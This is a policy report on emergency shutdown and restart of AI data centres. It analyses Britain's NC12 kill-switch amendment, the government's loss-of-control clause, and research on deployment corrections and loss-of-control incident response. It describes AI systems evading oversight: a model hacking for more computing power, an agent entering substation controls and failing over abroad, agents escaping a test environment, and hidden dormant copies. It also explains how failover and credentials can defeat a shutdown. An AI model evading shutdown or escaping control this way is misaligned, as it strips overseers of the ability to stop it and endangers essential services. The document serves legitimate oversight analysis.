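# Emergency preparedness at AI data centres: drills, government order channels and conditions for restart

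## What it takes to stop and restart an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Emergency preparedness at such a site means having arrangements to stop a dangerous AI system quickly and return the facility to service afterwards. Data-centre companies have long planned for fires, floods and power cuts. Planning for an emergency in which the software is the hazard is much newer, and governments have barely begun to require it, although an amendment proposed in Britain in 2026 would let ministers order a data centre to shut down.

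The main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People might misuse such a model, for instance to run a large cyberattack. Operators might also lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts outside their oversight and they cannot readily stop or correct it. To prepare for either case, a regulator could ask facilities to hold regular exercises, maintain a secure channel for government orders, report incidents, and meet certain conditions before restarting. The usefulness of these measures would depend on who runs the data centres and how the machines respond when someone tries to turn them off.

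### Who controls what

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how others may use it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The data-centre operator runs the building, the power and the cooling, and often the machines too. Some companies are both developer and operator. Meta, for example, trains its models in its own data centres. Other developers rent chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, which may lease its floor space from a firm that only runs buildings. The developer is then a tenant, a customer whose computing runs in someone else's data centre, usually alongside that of other customers.

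None of these companies has complete information. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set out a plan for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They noted that a cloud provider already knows how much computing each customer buys, because it bills for it. Tracing an incident to a particular provider, customer and model may still take forensic work. The provider may be able to take a model out of service entirely, but its contracts and technical permissions can limit that. A landlord further down the chain can switch off a hall without knowing whose model is running there. A government that sends its order to the wrong company will therefore either achieve nothing or shut down much more than it intended.

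A model is harder to stop if a business partner also holds the weights and runs it on its own machines, which the developer cannot switch off. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to make partners agree in advance to comply when the developer restricts or withdraws a model.

### Five places to stop a system

The narrowest step is to withdraw user access. A developer can block individual accounts, cap the number of requests, cut off everyone except a short list of essential customers, or pull the model from the market. These changes of settings can take effect within minutes, but deciding to make them takes longer. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its error-prone science model Galactica after three days, and few businesses had come to depend on either product. Withdrawal is a good remedy for misuse by outsiders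 but a poor one for a model that is itself misbehaving, because the weights survive and the developer's own staff can go on using it.

An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands or using websites over many steps, needs passwords, keys or access tokens to reach other computers. The developer or whoever issued these credentials can revoke them. In principle this is quick, though some tokens keep working until they expire. Revoking them disrupts only the agent's task and any other program that shares its keys. But the agent keeps running and can use any other credentials it has picked up. Responders therefore need a full list of the credentials it holds, which they may not have during a loss of control.

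A further step is to end the job, which is a program that scheduling software has spread over some number of machines. The developer's engineers can kill it, or the cloud provider can switch off the rented machines it runs on, without affecting other users of the data centre. Engineers design large clusters on the assumption that a stopped job is a broken job, so the software tries to start it again. A hosted model may also reappear in another region through failover, the automatic transfer of work from a stopped site to a working one. Whoever ends the job therefore has to disable automatic restart and failover as well.

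Whoever controls a cluster's outside network links can isolate it, which may be the developer, the cloud provider or the building operator. Isolation protects outside systems from anything running in the cluster, but it also cuts off every tenant that shares those links. Engineers can lose remote access too, as Facebook's did in 2021, unless they have an out-of-band channel, which is one that does not depend on the affected systems. The model may continue to run inside the isolated cluster, and isolation does not stop any copy that has already left.

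Cutting the power stops everything in the affected halls at once. The building operator has to do it, and must also keep the backup batteries and generators from taking over. O'Brien and colleagues had in mind only the parts of a data centre that host the model, but how precisely an operator can isolate those parts depends on the wiring. The effects also extend beyond the site. Meta wrote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on training those models, that starting or stopping a whole training job could instantly change a site's power demand by tens of megawatts. Such sudden swings are one reason Texas has legislated on disconnecting large data centres.

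Even a power cut leaves the weights on the disks. Destroying the weights, which O'Brien and colleagues call decommissioning, is a separate decision and works only if somebody knows where all the copies are. Their paper gives no measured times for revoking credentials, isolating a network or cutting power, so the speeds above cover only the mechanism, not the hours that people may spend finding the right person and arguing about whether to act.

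### Training runs and hosted models

The effects of stopping an AI data centre depend heavily on whether its chips are training a model or hosting one. Training, which produces a model, is typically a single job in which tens of thousands of chips work in lockstep for weeks or months, and nobody outside the company is waiting for an answer from it. Hosting means running many separate copies of a finished model for users, often in several regions, and customers notice within seconds when it stops.

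Training runs often stop. Meta's Llama 3 report covers 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, during which the job halted 466 times. Of those halts, 47 were planned and 419 were unplanned, or about one unplanned halt every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78 per cent of the unplanned halts. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful work, and only three halts required significant intervention by staff.

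A training run can be stopped and restarted because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run from which it can resume. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that when checkpoints were too far apart, restarted jobs fell back to the last one and lost a substantial amount of training. For a later model, the engineers saved checkpoints more often and added a graceful stop, which saves current progress before the job ends. If the emergency can wait a few minutes, a shutdown order that allows time for a graceful stop would result in almost no lost progress.

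*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 chips at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, spent up to 97 per cent of its time training. The company's engineers store backup checkpoints on machines that are unlikely to be taken down by the same fault as the originals. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that with 100,000 chips, something fails about every 18 minutes. Restarting all the chips together took up to 10 minutes, which left 44 per cent of the time for training. The Meta team raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each of which trains its own full copy of the model on part of the data. When a chip fails, its group drops out and recovers while the others continue.

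That design is good engineering, but it makes an emergency order to stop harder to carry out. A cluster of this size spans several buildings, and Meta keeps each group inside one building but spreads the groups across them. Cutting power to one building could leave the run going in the others on fewer chips. Stopping it would require ending the job itself or cutting power to every building.

These figures are also a poor guide to restarting after an emergency, because they describe one broken part in a facility that otherwise has power, cooling and a working network. They measure how fast a run can resume, but not how long it takes to know that it should. Salpekar and colleagues give a small example. On an earlier job with about 32,000 chips, numerical errors, some of them silent data corruption, caused 37 interruptions. The team eventually traced them all to seven machines, but each investigation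 took between several hours and several days, and a deliberately hidden cause could be harder to find.

### What a three-day halt costs

If a government halts a training run on 100,000 chips for 72 hours, the idle time is 7.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, that time is worth 14.4 million dollars.

The lost work adds little to the bill. Meta's system saves a permanent checkpoint every 100 training steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so an abrupt stop destroys at most about 33 minutes of training. At the same price, that is about 111,000 dollars, and half as much on average. Taking ten minutes to get all the chips going again would add 33,000 dollars. Idle time makes up about 99 per cent of the bill, and each further day costs 4.8 million dollars.

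Two dollars an hour is on the low side. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts actual October rentals of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. At those prices, the halt would cost $19.7 million or $25.4 million. For the newer B200 chip, one index stood at $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which would bring the total to $68.5 million. The B200 price is a single reading from a volatile market, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a glut of supply.

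A company that can afford 100,000 chips can tolerate these costs. The calculation leaves out salaries, missed deadlines and any damage to equipment, but most corrections would not change the conclusion that the length of a stoppage matters far more than how abruptly someone stops the training run. If nobody has settled beforehand what the developer must show before it restarts, each hour spent arguing about it will cost 200,000 dollars.

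None of this applies to hosting, where other people bear most of the loss. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a shutdown could break products customers had built on a model and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They wanted hospitals, utilities and similar users to have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

### Where the response plans came from

*Deployment corrections* appeared in September 2023, when most work on AI risk dealt with testing models before release. O'Brien and colleagues asked what a company should do if the tests missed something. They drew on cybersecurity, particularly the US standards agency NIST's incident-handling guide, which treats an emergency as a cycle of preparing, monitoring, acting and recovering. The actions they list range from blocking one user to disconnecting the power.

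One of the framework's invented scenarios shows why preparation matters. At one in the morning, a hosted model starts giving answers that have nothing to do with the questions. An automatic limit cuts off all but essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that there has been a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the written plan, orders an emergency shutdown without further approval, and alerts the government and the companies that supply the computing. The team later discovers that the model did the hacking to get itself more computing power. This response depends on a junior manager having the authority to act before anyone knows the cause. The framework lets each developer decide who should have that authority. It also covers only models that a company keeps behind an interface, since nobody can recall weights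 that are already public.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines the problem from the government's side. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. In an appendix on emergencies, they judged that shutting down an AI system is technically fairly straightforward while it remains inside data centres. Once it has spread to personal computers, shutting it down may be impossible, and the options they list for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid. They saw no technological hurdle to data-centre controls such as kill switches for chips. If they are right, the obstacles to stopping an AI system while it is still in data centres are mostly organisational.

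*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of what happens after the stop. It covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of a single data centre. Class 1 means shutting down computing clusters, whole cloud regions or parts of the network. In Class 2, the authorities shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because a system that has escaped one data centre is unlikely to have stopped at two or three. A government that can reach only one operator at a time would be poorly equipped to respond to such a spread.

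Within each class, the right response depends on the cause. If the trouble is accidental, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic, easily reset circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system is working to evade control, officials should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher insists on completing threat neutralisation (removing the danger) before relaxing containment (stopping the system). Otherwise the system may start again, perhaps from dormant copies it hid on other devices.

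The distinction is sensible but hard to use, because the paper doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. In the first hours they probably could not, so they would have to assume the worse case and keep the machines off. Gruetzemacher also argues that circuit breakers could be installed now with little political difficulty, and that a breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. The sums above support this for a training cluster, but a false alarm is more serious for a hosted model that a hospital relies on.

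### What the four preparations are for

Exercises test whether a plan works. In a tabletop exercise participants talk through a scenario, while in a live exercise they stop, isolate or move real systems. O'Brien and colleagues wanted operators to train on both the most likely events and the most damaging ones. Neither Barnett and colleagues nor Gruetzemacher supplies the missing measured times, so an operator will have to isolate a cluster to find out how long it takes. Only a live test is likely to reveal that the recovery software has restarted the job somewhere else.

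A secure order channel connects the government to people with the authority to act. It has to reach one of them at any hour, even when the network is down. O'Brien and colleagues suggested hotlines between developers and regulators, and a "phone line" between law enforcement and the companies that provide computing. The recipient also needs a way to check that an order is genuine, since a forged one would be an easy way to disable a competitor or a country's AI services.

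Incident reporting has to come before a government order, because a government cannot stop something it does not know about. Reports also help other developers. If one model shows a dangerous ability, models of similar size or design may share it, and O'Brien and colleagues thought such a discovery could call for action across the industry.

Restart conditions set out what a company must report, fix and get approved before it resumes operations. O'Brien and colleagues proposed banning redeployment until an independent review approves it, and warned that contracts promising customers a minimum level of service could push a developer to bring a dangerous model back too soon. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode", which would allow diagnostic checks before normal work resumes. Approval may involve more than one government. O'Brien and colleagues pointed to AstraZeneca,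 which paused a trial of its Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 after a participant fell ill and then needed the consent of regulators in five countries to continue. They left open what a developer should have to prove before it redeploys a withdrawn model.

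## Britain's proposed power to shut down AI data centres

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* combines all four preparations in a single piece of draft law. It would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, and would require data-centre operators to prepare to comply with such orders. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed it in 2026 as a new clause (hence "NC") for a bill already going through Parliament. The Bill updates the rules on how operators of essential services, such as health care, energy and drinking water, protect their computer systems. It also brings large data centres under those rules as an essential service in their own right.

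Eleven other MPs signed the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that Control AI, a group campaigning for stricter AI regulation, backed the plan and that the government had not endorsed it. The Bill went to the House of Lords without NC12, and in October the government added its own clause, which takes a different approach.

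### What counts as an emergency

NC12 would allow the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, to create the shutdown power through regulations. Nothing would change for any data centre until a minister had written those regulations. Sobel calls the resulting powers "last-resort powers".

To use these powers, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that the computer systems behind essential services had been compromised. An AI system deployed by a data centre must have caused or contributed to the compromise, and the compromise must pose a catastrophic risk.

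The Bill gives "compromise" a broad meaning, which the government set out in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), a list of changes for peers to debate in September. It includes unauthorised access to a system, anything that makes such access possible, and anything that harms the system's availability or reliability. A flood of traffic that slows a hospital's network would count. A password that an AI agent had stolen but not yet used would probably count too, which would give ministers some room to act before the agent did any damage.

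"Catastrophic risk" is also defined broadly, as a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant loss of Britain's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Lives don't have to be in danger, so a cyberattack that took down the appointment systems of many hospitals for a week could qualify, although it would fall well short of what Gruetzemacher calls catastrophic.

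The minister would not have to know why the AI system was causing harm, because the definition covers both autonomous and non-autonomous causes, whether the system is acting on its own or criminals have hijacked it. This is sensible, because responders who could not yet tell an accident from an attack could stop the machines first and investigate afterwards.

### What operators would have to do

If ministers made the regulations, they would have to impose duties on the operators of data centres used to train, deploy or run AI systems. Sobel lists four duties and allows for others.

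Operators would have to install whatever technical infrastructure they need to comply with a shutdown order. The amendment leaves the details to the regulations. An operator with one large switch for the whole building could claim to have met the duty, but to obey an order against a single AI system, it would have to cut off every other customer too. Equipment that can isolate one hall or end one customer's jobs would cost more but be far more useful.

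They would also have to provide secure communication channels for the Secretary of State. NC12 does not specify who must answer at night or how that person would recognise a forged order.

Emergency exercises would have to be regular, and their stated purpose is to ensure that an operator can receive an order safely and carry it out. A tabletop exercise cannot show that the machines stop, so meeting that purpose would seem to require at least some live exercises. Ministers would again decide how often "regular" means.

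Under the last duty, a data centre's operator would have to follow a "post-mortem" process before resuming operations. This includes reporting the incident and taking measures to prevent a repeat. No specific person or body has to approve the restart, and there is no standard for judging whether the measures are good enough. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, wanted an independent review to approve any redeployment.

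This last duty also has a gap, because it applies only when a data centre resumes. NC12 allows a minister to shut down an AI system while leaving the data centre running, and no condition would then govern the AI system's return. The narrower and less disruptive order therefore comes with the weaker safeguard. Ministers could fix this in the regulations, since Sobel's list of duties is not exhaustive.

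All four duties fall on data-centre operators, not developers. That works for a company such as Meta, which is both. But in a rented data centre, the operator would have to prevent a fault from recurring in software it does not own and may not be able to inspect.

The Secretary of State would have to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help enforce the rules, and those authorities would have to take it into account. A council might, for example, refuse planning permission for an AI data centre whose design made it impossible to isolate one hall.

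### Enforcement, Parliament and the courts

An operator that failed to comply with any of these duties would commit a criminal offence, though Sobel does not set a penalty. The offence covers the duties of preparation and restart but does not expressly cover disobeying the shutdown order. As drafted, an operator would be more clearly guilty if it skipped its annual drill than if it ignored a shutdown order. Ministers could presumably close this gap by adding a duty to obey, and they probably would.

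The regulations could also let the Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary of State chooses, step in if there is a reasonable belief that an operator is committing the offence, has committed it or may be about to. Officials could then close the premises, turn off systems or order others to do so, and take any other action necessary to control the risk from an AI emergency.

After stepping in, the Secretary of State would have to give the operator written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and explain its right to go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. NC12 requires notice only of action that officials have already taken, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown. Advance notice might be unwise if the AI system could read the operator's email.

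NC12 provides a right to go to court over the enforcement powers, but not over the shutdown order itself. An operator that obeyed the order immediately would have no express right under NC12 to challenge it or claim compensation. It could ask for judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions, but that does not normally lead to compensation. An operator that delayed until officials arrived to turn off the power would have a clearer route to compensation, although a judge might not be sympathetic. A better draft would offer compensation to operators that comply.

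Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to give both Houses of Parliament a report setting out the order and the reasons for it, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each. The minister would not have to win a vote, and the shutdown would have no expiry date, so it could continue even if both Houses criticised it.

The government would also have to report to Parliament every six months on the causes and potential causes of AI emergencies. The reports would have to cover hostile uses of AI, autonomous cyberattacks, and the development of systems that could escape human oversight, including what Sobel calls "superintelligent AI", which the amendment mentions nowhere else.

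### A hypothetical emergency

Suppose a cloud provider runs a large data centre west of London. One of its tenants is a developer whose AI agent schedules maintenance for a dozen British electricity and water companies. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, engineers at two of the electricity companies notice that the agent is logging in to substation controls that it has no permission to use. When they block one account, the agent logs in through another.

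The companies alert the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, and the agency wakes the Secretary of State. NC12 provides for neither step. It requires incident reporting only after a shutdown, so the early warning would depend on the Bill's separate reporting rules or on someone making a phone call.

The incident easily meets the legal test because the agent has gained unauthorised access to systems that an essential service relies on, the developer has made the agent available to operators of essential services, and regional power cuts are reasonably likely. The minister can act at 2.45 without knowing whether the agent has malfunctioned or somebody has hijacked it.

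The next decision is what to stop. An order against the agent alone would spare the other tenants, but NC12 does not specify who would receive it. The developer knows where the copies are running, while the cloud provider has the secure channel and can switch off the rented machines. Suppose the order goes to the provider, which ends the agent's jobs at half past three. If nobody has disabled failover, the agent may restart in the provider's Irish data centre ten minutes later, with the stolen accounts still working.

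Officials might now shut down the whole British site to be safe. That would cut off the other tenants, perhaps including a hospital group, without affecting the copy in Ireland. The most useful step would be for the electricity companies to revoke the agent's credentials and disconnect it from their networks, but NC12 gives ministers no power to order that.

By the following Sunday, the minister has to explain the shutdown to Parliament. The provider has to finish its post-mortem before it can reopen. It can delete the agent and tighten access rules, but only the developer can work out why the agent behaved as it did. The hospital group has to wait for that investigation even though it has nothing to do with the agent. At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 33.6 million dollars of computing time in the first week. The provider obeyed at once,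 so NC12 gives it no claim for compensation. The tenants have no claim whether or not the provider obeys.

The power would probably still be worth having in this emergency. Stopping the British copies would remove part of the problem, and an exercise a few months earlier might well have revealed the Irish failover. But the order would work properly only if the developer and the electricity companies acted at the same time, and NC12 imposes no duties on either.

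### Models still in training

The hypothetical agent was already in use. The outcome changes if the developer is still training it.

Both versions of the shutdown power apply only in an AI emergency, which must involve an AI system that a data centre has "used or deployed". Sobel defines this as making the system available to a substantial number of individuals in the United Kingdom, or to providers and operators of essential services. A model in training is normally available to neither group, nor is a finished model that a company keeps for its own researchers. If such a model broke out of its test environment and attacked the electricity grid, NC12 would not allow the minister to order a shutdown, even though the compromise would be real and the risk catastrophic. OpenAI agents that were also supposed to be confined to a test hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

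Control AI has made a larger claim for the amendment. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said on X that it would help where the government has reason to believe that superintelligent AI "is being developed on UK soil", Computer Weekly reported. The amendment's wording does not support this, because a superintelligence under development would not yet be available to the public. Its mere existence would not compromise anybody's computer systems either, so the claim would be wrong even on a broad reading of "deployed".

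In Miotti's other example, attackers use British data centres to launch cyberattacks. NC12 would apply if they were misusing a popular chatbot. It might not apply if they rented chips and ran a private copy of a model, since nobody else could use that copy. The government might argue that a freely downloadable model is "available" to everyone, but a court would have to decide whether that makes the private copy a deployed system.

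NC12 could still affect training, because its duties on operators explicitly cover data centres used for that purpose. A site that only trains models would need shutdown equipment, a secure channel and regular exercises. If its operator neglected these duties, officials could use the enforcement powers to close the premises or turn off its systems. A court might limit those powers to emergencies, because the last item on the list refers to one. Even if it did not, ministers could not use them against a site that had met all its duties but was training something dangerous.

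Large data centres count as essential services under the Bill, so their operators are among the "operators of essential services" to whom a system might be available. If a cloud provider used a tenant's unreleased model to manage its cooling, this would arguably be a second way for the model to count as deployed. That use would be a strange basis for an emergency order, and a developer's lawyers would challenge it.

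The most likely explanation for the restriction is that the Bill concerns the security of essential services, and amendments have to stay within a Bill's scope. In practice the restriction is still backwards, because NC12 gives ministers power only over hosted models, which are the most disruptive to stop, and not over training runs, which are the least. It also makes both kinds of data centre pay for the equipment.

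Adding "or under development" to the definition would solve half the problem. Ministers would also need to be able to act without an existing compromise, for example on evidence that a model had tried to evade its developer's controls. That would be a much bigger power, and someone in government would have to know what was happening inside a training run.

### How the government's own clause replaced it

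When Sobel proposed his amendment, ministers already held that the expert regulators for each field should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The minister Kanishka Narayan had stated this position in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question. On this view, the medical regulator would deal with a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator with a lending algorithm, and there would be little need to regulate the company that trained the underlying model.

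The Bill likewise covered data centres because attackers might target them, not because of what a tenant's AI system might do to others from inside them. In May 2026 an MP asked whether the government would change the Bill in response to the weaknesses that new AI models were exposing. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that cyber risk was a major reason for including data centres and that the government would keep the matter under review.

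In early June 2026, NC12 was pending for the Commons report stage, when MPs consider amendments to a bill, but it was not added to the Bill. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own version of the shutdown power. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

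Some peers challenged the Bill's focus on buildings. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Clement-Jones and the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the Bill regulates. They said it was meant to find out whether the government thought the Bill covered generative AI, including AI agents. If Parliament had adopted it, developers would have had their own security duties. Kidron also wanted the communications regulator, Ofcom, to be able to apply the Bill to a data centre below its size threshold if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life. Clement-Jones had also drafted a clause to give the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, inspection and enforcement powers.

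The government prefers to regulate AI at the point of use. This makes sense for most products: the danger of a lending algorithm, for example, depends on how a bank uses it. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a model that escapes during testing has no point of use, and no hospital or bank regulator is watching it. The July incident drew attention to this gap. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

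The government's tone changed in the autumn. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He said ministers were considering how the Bill could deal better with loss of control, for instance by having near misses reported and AI incidents properly investigated. He also confirmed that the government was taking its "first steps" towards a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The government was therefore only beginning this planning while peers were debating whether ministers should have an emergency power.

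A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled a new clause on the loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The clause became part of the Bill on 26 October. The planned measures are security requirements, duties to notify the authorities of incidents and to preserve evidence, expert review, and inspections. Many of the important definitions will come later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

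This clause is for finding out what happened and preventing it from happening again. Preserving evidence is an improvement on NC12, which requires a post-mortem but does not stop a developer from deleting the logs first. Notification would also give ministers the early warning they lacked in the hypothetical emergency. But none of the four measures is an order to stop, and they do not include the secure channel or regular exercises that would prepare a data centre to receive one.

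The deferred definitions will determine whether the clause covers AI agents still in internal testing, as the words "used or deployed" did in NC12. If the regulations define an AI agent or a loss of control in terms of products already on the market, the government will repeat Sobel's mistake. If they include agents in internal testing, the clause will cover more than NC12 did, though with milder powers.

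The Bill was still in the Lords on 12 October. The Lords have since changed it, so the Commons must agree to the new text before the Bill can become law. Even then, developers will not know their duties under the AI clause until ministers have consulted on and made the regulations.

### Directions on national security

Clause 43 of the Bill comes closer to an emergency power, although it does not mention AI. It lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations when a risk to national security arises. Large data centres should be among those organisations, so a minister could perhaps use a direction to have a dangerous system switched off. By late August the government had proposed extending the clause to other businesses that carry out essential activities or supply them.

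It also proposed "vendor-related directions", which would apply where using another company's goods or services in an important computer system creates a risk to national security. The minister could order the customer to stop using the product, or to remove, disable or modify it, even if the supplier was in another country. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate.

This power would fill the gap in the hypothetical emergency, because a minister could use it to order the electricity companies to disconnect the agent wherever its copies were running. The procedure is less suited to an emergency on a Sunday morning. Ministers must first specify in regulations which organisations, or kinds of organisation, can receive such an order, and both Houses must normally approve those regulations beforehand. In urgent cases ministers could make the regulations immediately, but they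 would lapse after 28 days, not counting parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. The order must also allow a reasonable period for compliance. A government that expected to need this power against an AI agent would have to list the electricity companies well in advance.

Combining these directions with the new AI clause could do part of what Sobel wanted, but the data centres would still not have rehearsed a shutdown. An operator directed to shut down a tenant's AI system would have to work out how on the spot.

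### What MPs asked for in November

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started a long-term inquiry into AI in October, after what it called another week of public friction over AI safety. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee promised to use the evidence it heard, including evidence on how companies report incidents, to assess the Bill's new protections. It published its first findings on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

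The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to restrict or halt deployment, and recommended that the government close them all. The government's clause had already been in the Bill for more than three weeks, so the committee evidently did not think it was enough.

Its argument begins with the AI Security Institute. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and the committee called its work invaluable, but it is not a regulator and depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when government and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The risk of such a disagreement is the best argument for a shutdown power, because if the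 institute concluded that a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer's view would currently prevail.

*Guardrails for growth* treats the control of training and of models used inside companies as a separate gap, and calls for "enforceable containment" there. This is a better division of the problem than Sobel's, because a power to halt deployment deals with models that people are already using and containment rules deal with the rest. The committee also suggested that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would place responsibility on the companies that understand the models. Data centres would still need duties of their own, because somebody has to be able to switch off the machines if the developer has lost control of them or refuses to cooperate.

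The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved some way towards the committee's position on 30 November. He set out four principles, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the committee's chair: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers must report incidents rapidly, independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, and AI should serve the public good. He also quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

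Burnham offered these principles to start an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, rather than as a new clause for the Bill. The word "intervene" does not specify whether the government, the developer or the data-centre operator would act, and deciding that is most of what a law on the subject would have to do.

### Objections to a national shutdown power

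Most of the computing power behind frontier AI and the companies that control it are outside Britain. The business committee acknowledged that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Kelly's article discussed a related complaint, that a kill switch is only a partial solution while British firms still rely on foreign technology. Baroness Ludford proposed requiring a national strategy to reduce that reliance.

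Miotti replies that a country is not truly sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug" on threats from its own soil. The point is fair, because Britain can be responsible for the data centres it has, and those will matter more if companies build larger ones in Britain. For now, though, the sovereignty argument supports a power over models hosted in Britain much better than it supports Control AI's hopes of stopping superintelligence. For models hosted abroad, ordering British customers to disconnect would be more useful than ordering a British data centre to shut down.

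Failover is a more practical difficulty, as the hypothetical emergency showed, because the site that takes over may be in another country or belong to another company. NC12 partly addresses this by allowing orders against AI systems as well as buildings. Every operator of an AI data centre in Britain would also have a secure channel, so the government could contact several of them at once. Regular exercises would give operators a reason to find out where their tenants' work goes when a site fails. None of these measures covers a copy of the system running overseas. Requiring developers to disable failover when they receive an order would help, since they often control the software that performs it.

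Shutting down a data centre also harms tenants that have nothing to do with the emergency. In the worst case, the order could cause the kind of disruption to essential services that it was meant to prevent. A minister could stop only the AI system and leave the other tenants alone, but only if the operator has installed equipment that can separate one tenant from another. Even then, NC12 does not require the minister to choose the narrower order when it would work, or to weigh the damage that the wider one would do. General principles of public law would impose some limits, but it would be safer to write these requirements into the clause, as the government did when it made its vendor-related directions subject to tests of necessity and proportionality.

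The last objection is that NC12 would let a minister close a private business before any court had looked at the evidence, under a definition of catastrophe that includes large-scale disruption to services. Ministers would also write much of the detail themselves, in regulations. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) made the same complaint about the government's own clause, objecting that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

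NC12 is at least more open than the government's proposals. It would require the Secretary of State to publish the reasons for a shutdown within seven days, with no exception for national security. Under the government's vendor-related directions, ministers could withhold their reasons from the recipient on security grounds and forbid it to reveal that the direction existed. A minister who closes a data centre should have to explain why, though complete openness may be impractical during an attack by a foreign state.

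The protection in court is weaker. Clement-Jones proposed letting companies appeal against penalties under the Bill's national-security provisions to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court that would decide the case afresh rather than only check whether the minister had followed the rules. A similar right for operators that obey a shutdown order would have few drawbacks and would remove the odd advantage that NC12 gives to those that resist. An automatic expiry date, which the government accepted for its urgent regulations, would also help. If a shutdown lapsed after 28 days without Parliament's approval, ministers would have a strong reason to settle the restart conditions quickly.

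## Incident reporting rules in Britain, the EU, California and New York

In the hypothetical emergency west of London, the government found out about the rogue agent because two electricity companies chose to call the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A reporting law would make such a call compulsory. Britain, the EU, California and New York have each passed or are preparing one. Britain's rules require the data centre's operator to report incidents that disrupt its service or threaten to. The other three require the developer to report when its model causes serious harm or, in a few cases, behaves dangerously.

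### What British data centres would have to report

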